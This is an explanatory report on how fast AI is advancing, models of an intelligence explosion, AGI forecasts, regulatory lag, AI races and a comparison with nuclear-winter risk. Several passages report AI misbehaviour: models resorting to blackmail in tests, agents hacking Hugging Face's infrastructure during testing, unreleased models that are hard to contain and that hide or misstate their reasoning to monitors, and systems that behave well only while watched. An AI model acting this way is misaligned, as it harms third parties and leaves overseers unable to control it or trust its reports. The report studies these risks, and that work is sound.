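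Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss, or prediction error, of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own software that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as the rate of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

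The recent improvement in OpenAI's pretraining is striking because it had barely improved for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering.

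Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not correct for this, the early trend could look flatter than it was, which would exaggerate the contrast with 2026. But the change came too early to explain the steep fall since February.

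A sevenfold acceleration in loss also does not mean that abilities are improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Kaplan (2026) stresses this omission in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes a similar record for Anthropic. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of the omission by studying reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable reasoning models overall.

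These gains led to new mathematical results in autumn 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Days later OpenAI released AI solutions to two optimisation problems, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* as the field's two big open problems. These results show that AI can go beyond what people already know, though proofs are about the easiest research product to check.

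### How much AI research AI now does

If AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next. Two companies have published measures of how much AI systems contribute to this research.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be too high if those models overrate Claude's part.

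OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 46% is not AI's share of OpenAI's research, because staff presumably kept many tasks for themselves and other tasks were much longer.

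If agents fail slightly more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in practice, as OpenAI's figure suggests, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is probably no more than about three hours, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Familiarity with the work could explain a gap of that size. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so AI is clearly getting better at real research too.

Neither measure shows how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and made no difference to the rest, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

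With access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had informed them most, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

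### Could AI progress feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. In the simplest model, better software lets the same computers do more AI research, which produces still better software. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Let software quality be the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do. Suppose that each doubling of all the research effort so far gives *r* doublings of quality. The reasoning then goes as follows:

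1. To double quality once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of quality therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the doubling before it.
3. If AI supplies all the effort, each doubling of quality also doubles the speed at which effort accumulates.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but AI supplies effort twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long and progress accelerates. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. The dividing line is *r* = 1. The table shows how long ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, would take if the first took one year.

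| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years |

One of the most detailed estimates comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Houlden assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort would double the efficiency of AI software about 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also allowed for an immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and for limits on how good software can get. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance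 that more than ten years of progress would.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated *r*, the returns to software R&D, from the history of software in *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024). It found an *r* of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. Estimates for some other areas, including computer vision, were above 1 but very uncertain.

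No one yet knows whether *r* is above or below 1. The historical data come from human researchers working on particular kinds of software, and AI research may be different. Researchers also usually gained computing power as their numbers grew, so some of the progress credited to their effort may have come from better hardware. In that case, the true *r* for software research on a fixed stock of computers would be lower than estimated.

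But computing power is also growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If the stock of computers running AI researchers keeps growing exponentially and *r* is below 1, the model settles into steady growth, with software quality doubling *r*/(1 − *r*) times for every doubling of computing power, or about 2.3 times if *r* is 0.7. So a value below 1 rules out an explosion from software alone, but progress could still be very fast for as long as companies can keep adding computers.

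### Would scarce computing power block the feedback?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Better software might let a company run twice as many automated researchers on its computers, but they would share the same capacity for testing ideas. If most ideas were already waiting to be tested, the extra researchers would add little.

Economists model this with a formula in which the rate of research, *Y*, depends on labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*:

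*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, neither can fully do so. If *C* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Unlimited AI labour could then make research at most four times as fast if ρ = −0.5, or 32 times as fast if ρ = −0.2. Scarce computing power could therefore stop an intelligence explosion early or hardly restrain it, depending on a modest difference in ρ, which is hard to measure.

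Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model implied that labour could readily replace computing power. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the result reversed, and the two looked like complements, meaning that researchers need both together.

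Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that a severe bottleneck is unlikely. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and learn more from small ones, and more efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics reply that some improvements show up only in the largest models, so testing them will always take a lot of compute. Both arguments are reasonable, and historical data can't settle the dispute because no company has had abundant researchers and a fixed supply of chips.

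METR's work at Anthropic gives some support to people who expect AI progress to accelerate. According to Mowshowitz, it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic was still rapidly buying computing power at the time, so the finding is better evidence about the next year than about what would happen if AI labour grew a hundredfold and the number of chips did not.

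The most aggressive forecasts extend these recent trends. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks to be automated will be no harder than the first. METR's results on judgement suggest they will be harder, since choosing a research direction is central to research and difficult to check.

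### When might AGI arrive?

Leaders of AI companies expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029), according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another co-founder, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg has used that term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a lower bar than matching the best human scientists. OpenAI has a narrower goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

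Forecasts from outside the companies have generally been later. In early 2026, central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power were in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition of AGI.

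The companies' leaders have seen unreleased models, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of AGI, and people with the same information still disagree. The survey's respondents have less of a conflict of interest, but they answered before AI could do a full day's programming or prove a famous conjecture.

AGI could therefore plausibly arrive before 2030 without an intelligence explosion. For that to happen, either AI's progress on work that can be checked must carry over to work that depends on judgement, or checkable work alone must advance AI research far enough to find another way of teaching judgement. If neither happens, AI could keep proving theorems and writing software at superhuman speed while people still decide which problems are worth solving, and AGI by Hassabis's definition could be many years away.

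## Why would a faster arrival be more dangerous?

AGI could arrive fast in two senses. It could come early, which would leave little time to prepare, or the final stretch of progress could be rapid, which would leave little time to react. Forecasters often expect the two together, but either could happen without the other. For example, a company could reach AGI in 2028 through steady improvement, or in 2045 through a sudden intelligence explosion.

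A faster arrival could lower *w*, the chance of getting through the transition safely, in four main ways. Part of each problem would remain no matter how slowly AGI arrived.

| Problem | What speed adds | What would remain if AGI came slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished alignment research | Less research before systems become dangerous | The problem may be too hard, or developers may neglect it |
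| Unlearned lessons | A stronger model arrives before people have understood the last failure | Some systems may give no warning |
| Late laws | Rules begin after the systems they were meant for are out of date | Legislators may disagree about whether there is a danger |
| Seizure of power | A lead of a few months becomes a larger gap in ability | AI could still replace the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on |

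### Time to solve problems and learn from mistakes

Success at alignment depends on how much of the research people finish before systems become dangerous, and the number of years available is only a rough guide to that. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, a two-year transition could contain as much safety work as a twenty-year one. The AI agents that beat experienced researchers at reducing known faults are some evidence that this could happen, but they had automatic scores to work with. Deciding whether to trust a superhuman system takes judgement, and METR has found AI weaker at that. AI labour would therefore probably speed up building capable systems more than checking them.

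Anthropic's work on blackmail by AI models gives a rough idea of how long a correction takes. The company reported the behaviour in mid-2025 and released its first model with the improved training, Claude Opus 4.5, that November. Over the same months, METR's longest measured time horizon more than doubled. The correction was only partial, since later models still broke rules during security tests.

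Engineers in most fields learn from accidents small enough to survive, and AI developers have begun to do the same. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the incident started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely. By 23 July, the House of Representatives had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

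That is a quick response, but it began with a failure that people had noticed. Anthropic took seven months to find the security incident of January 2026. If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows during a delay of *D* months by a factor of

2^(*D*/*d*)

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 3.8-fold in seven months. A developer that took seven months to spot a fault in one model could by then be training a far more capable model with the same fault.

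Extra time helps less if early failures don't resemble the later, larger ones. A system that detected people were watching might behave well until it no longer needed to, in which case more years of observation would only add to people's false confidence.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give the broadest account of why speed matters. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

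Their argument is based on growth rates. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. This growth adds little to the combined total while AI does a tiny share of the work. Suppose AI labour equals 1% of human labour and grows tenfold a year, while human labour stays the same. The combined total grows by about 9% in the first year and by a factor of 5.5 in the third.

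MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that officials would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

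A faster arrival would be more dangerous because people and institutions would not speed up nearly as much as technology. If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same path with different dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US drug regulator met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice of the meeting, and designing a vaccine faster with AI would not shorten that notice period.

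They claim that people would make worse decisions during rapid progress, and that some of those decisions would be hard to reverse. They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress, since it would also bring new medicines and wealth sooner.

An obvious reply is to leave the new problems to aligned superintelligence, if people manage to build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Someone searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, may achieve little that AI won't soon do faster. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

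- A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company, and would then control any superintelligence that came later.
- Treaties, elections and new institutions can take years, even with excellent advice.
- Early rules can set lasting precedents. Countries are now negotiating norms for autonomous weapons, and the main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
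- Rivals can agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but a country that had already won would have no reason to sign.

Slower progress would largely solve the problem of treaties and elections. It would help less with bargaining, because at any speed the likely winner loses interest in sharing as its victory becomes clearer.

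They suggest that an earlier arrival might not always be worse, because starting an intelligence explosion sooner could make it less steep. Developers would already have used up some of the available software improvements. Suppose that software for a fixed stock of computers could improve 10,000-fold before reaching its limits. If people have already achieved a 100-fold improvement when AI takes over the research, only another 100-fold remains. That is about seven doublings, compared with 13 if AI had taken over at the start. People would also have had useful AI advice for longer. But they would have less time to prepare, so the proposal makes sense only if a steep transition is more dangerous than an early one. Companies that already wanted to move quickly could also use the proposal to justify doing so.

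### Laws that arrive late

The draft SAFE AI Act shows how far legislation can fall behind AI development, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer drafted it to set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

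If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in 18 months and become 32 times as long. The time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to 864 hours, which is more than five months of full-time work. Evaluators who had planned for systems that could complete half of all three-day projects unaided would start their jobs with systems that could complete half of all five-month projects.

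The 18 months would also begin only once the bill became law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. Each further 3.6 months of debate would add a doubling.

Voluntary commitments can start much sooner. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The White House later told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

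| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing of the accord to the auditor deadline | 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Signing of the accord to the deadline for minimum standards | 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's January 2026 incident to its discovery | 7 months | 3.8-fold | 2-fold |
| Passage of the SAFE AI Act to the start of most measures | 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

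The accord is quick partly because nobody has to vote on it, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise just as quickly.

A time horizon 32 times as long does not make a model 32 times as dangerous, and the trend may not last. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so the long delay applies mainly to routine testing and standards. A law can also be written to stay useful as models improve. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the proposal "is built to adapt as the technology changes". The draft would also let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, which would make it easier for regulation to keep up, but the agency could not use that power until it took effect.

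Legislators also have to decide how much evidence to wait for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on weak evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to act at all.

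Speed makes the dilemma worse because evidence takes time to collect. At the current doubling time, AI systems improve about tenfold during a year-long study, so the models it describes are out of date when it appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

If insurance cost nothing, that comparison could justify acting on almost any imagined danger. Their better argument is that much of the preparation they recommend would cost little if the intelligence explosion never came. This argument supports measures such as audits, incident reporting and training for officials. A long ban on new models would cost far more if the danger proved small, so it needs stronger evidence.

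### Leads and races

Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If time horizons double every seven months, the leader's models have horizons 1.8 times as long as the rival's. The ratio is 3.2 if they double every 3.6 months, and it would be 64 if an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month. A six-month lead could be a commercial advantage when the doubling time is seven months, but could give the leader a chance to dominate everyone else when it is one month.

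However, a gap in ability may not bring lasting power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

A faster arrival could also widen the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI available to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains such exploratory models, and the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. But in a steep transition, using unreleased models internally could put a company's staff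 many doublings ahead of the governments supposed to supervise them.

Developers who understand these dangers may still hurry, because each fears what will happen if another reaches AGI first. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how this works. Two developers, A and B, are equally close to building AGI, and each can take care or rush. Winning is worth 100 points, losing to a rival who builds AGI safely is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If only one rushes, that developer always wins the race, but the risk is 20%. If both rush, their chances are even again and the risk is 30%.

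| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 57, B 57 (5% risk) | A 16, B 80 (20% risk) |
| **A rushes** | A 80, B 16 (20% risk) | A 42, B 42 (30% risk) |

When both take care, each expects 0.95 × (100 + 20)/2 = 57 points. But A expects more points by rushing, whether B takes care (80 instead of 57) or rushes (42 instead of 16). B faces the same choice. So both rush, and each expects 42 points instead of the 57 they could have expected if both had taken care. The risk of catastrophe is also six times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

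Fear of catastrophe does little to restrain the players in this game. Even if B takes care, A will rush unless A thinks rushing carries a risk of catastrophe above 43%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that real officials might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

Making defeat less damaging works better. If the winner had to share the benefits, so that losing was worth 80 points, each developer would do better by taking care, whatever the other did. An early agreement to share power, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, could therefore make the transition safer without anyone becoming more altruistic, though it would be difficult to make the winner keep its promise.

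Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AGI race between the United States and China. A country could race and lose. It could provoke a war, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind might attack first, or because the race could worsen a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Or people could lose control of the AI, in which case the winning country would lose too. They expect racing to take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on alignment.

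Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should compete hard because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. His argument has some merit, since a developer ten months ahead can delay a dangerous model for a month and still be first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list a strong lead among the ways to slow the most rapid period. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan depends on China not attacking first and on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants this, and add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

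It is also unclear whether China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and spread almost all of the story that it is. The United States has also loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. China could still start racing if its leaders came to believe that the United States was.

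There is better evidence of a race between companies. In early 2026, when Anthropic refused on safety grounds to meet the US Defense Department's terms, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that within a fortnight both companies warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed to go public.

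Yet OpenAI decided to slow Astra, which is hard to explain if companies always do best by rushing. OpenAI acted first, and Axios reported that Anthropic then said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Real companies have reasons for caution that the game leaves out, including their reputations, the risk of lawsuits and the opinions of their staff.

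Rapid progress and races between rivals make each other worse. Faster progress makes a lead more valuable, which gives rivals more reason to race, and racing speeds up progress further. Races can also happen without rapid progress, since rivals could cut corners for twenty years as easily as for two.

### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it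 for the people monitoring them.

Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

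Anonymous accounts can't show how common these fears are, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the main claim in its reply, and some of the concern is public. According to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

Anthropic is right that a model can be dangerous even when it is only used internally. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse, but the model can still act on the company's own systems, help build its successor and escape onto the internet. Withholding the best models also widens the gap between the company and everyone else, which may make a seizure of power easier.

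### Could slow adoption leave enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that worries about speed are misdirected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that new methods may appear within months, but that turning them into reliable products takes longer, and that organisations need decades to rebuild their work around those products. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

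If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has longer to adapt than time horizons suggest. Failures would appear first in limited settings, and regulators could deal with them one industry at a time. Hospitals and banks would have their own reasons to keep unreliable systems away from important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little damage if people limit what it can access. They therefore recommend making society more resilient and oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers.

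Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption was already faster than this account implied, because professionals were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them. This point is fairer about individuals than about institutions. A doctor can consult a chatbot immediately, but a hospital that wants to let AI prescribe drugs must still deal with regulators, insurers and its own staff.

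A stronger reply is that some of the worst dangers do not require wide adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the most alarming incidents so far, including the attack on Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was limited, as they would expect given their emphasis on defences. But those defences faced today's models, and an intelligence explosion inside a company could produce much stronger models before the rest of the economy had adopted the old ones.

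In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of their main opponents, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

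This leaves a narrower disagreement about whether such a system is close. If it is decades away, slow adoption gives institutions time to learn from weaker AI. If an AI company builds it within a few years, slow adoption in hospitals and banks will do little to protect them from what happens inside that company.

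## How does the risk from AGI compare with that from nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, which has given scientists time to study what a nuclear war would do and diplomats time to negotiate treaties, inspections and hotlines. Such a war could start today with existing weapons, but it would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. A loss of control to superintelligence could be permanent even if few people died, although AGI does not exist yet.

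### How a nuclear war could cause a famine

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger rather than from the explosions. The theory of nuclear winter explains how, in six steps:

1. Heat from the explosions sets fire to cities, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings.
2. Where there is enough to burn, the fires merge into a firestorm, and a column of hot air carries soot upwards.
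3. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it and rises further, into the stratosphere.
4. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere is above the rain, so soot there lasts for years and spreads around the world.
5. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier, and harvests fail.
6. Countries keep what food they have, and those that depend on imports starve.

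Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, applied this reasoning to a small war. They found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on subtropical cities could cool the climate for years, though together they have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal.

In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues extended the calculation to food supplies. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people each country could still feed. Soot is measured in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, and explosive power in kilotons (kt) of TNT.

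| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kt | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kt | 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kt | 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kt | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
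| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kt | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kt | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These are the sources of the widely quoted estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would kill over two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia over five billion. In the largest war, the world's farmland would cool by up to 15°C on average. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler during the last ice age than it is now.

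Both headline figures assume very large attacks. India and Pakistan had about 350 warheads between them in early 2025, too few for the 500-weapon war. The American–Russian scenario uses 4,400 warheads, more than the nine nuclear-armed states now have deployed in total. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, suggests 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war. It also says countries would probably use about half their arsenals, and recommends modelling a mix of urban and other targets.

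The death tolls also depend on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade would stop and that nobody would switch to hardier crops or to foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. If people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. Such cooperation is hard to imagine just after a nuclear war, but some trade and adaptation seem likely.

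### The dispute over soot

By contrast, Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, found no nuclear winter in any of their simulations of the smallest of these wars. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and simulated the fireball and the fires as well as the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg usually assumed, but the vast majority of it never rose above weather systems.

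Reisner's team found roughly the same cooling as earlier researchers when they simulated putting 5 Tg of soot into the upper part of the weather layer, between about 9 and 13 kilometres up. So the two sides broadly agree about what high-altitude soot would do, but disagree about how much would get there.

That depends largely on how much fuel there is to burn. Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with far less fuel than a crowded South Asian city. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study of the same 100-weapon war, partly supports both sides. According to ZME Science, it found that burning dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, but suburban fires would have little or no effect on the climate.

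Wildfires have partly tested this theory. Smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 warmed in the sun and rose high into the stratosphere, as predicted. But those fires put at most 0.02 Tg of soot there, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table. They show that soot can rise this way, but not that burning cities would send up millions of tonnes of it.

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, since nuclear weapons are less useful to a country that would starve after its own successful attack. This possible bias is a reason to examine the Los Alamos simulation closely, but it cannot show that the simulation is wrong. The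 2020 study, which also came from a weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found substantial cooling in some cases.

The National Academies committee did not take a side. It concluded that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the famine, and that the fires and the human response are the least certain parts. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation of a small nuclear war on that border, in which the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year and the effects lasted about six years. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

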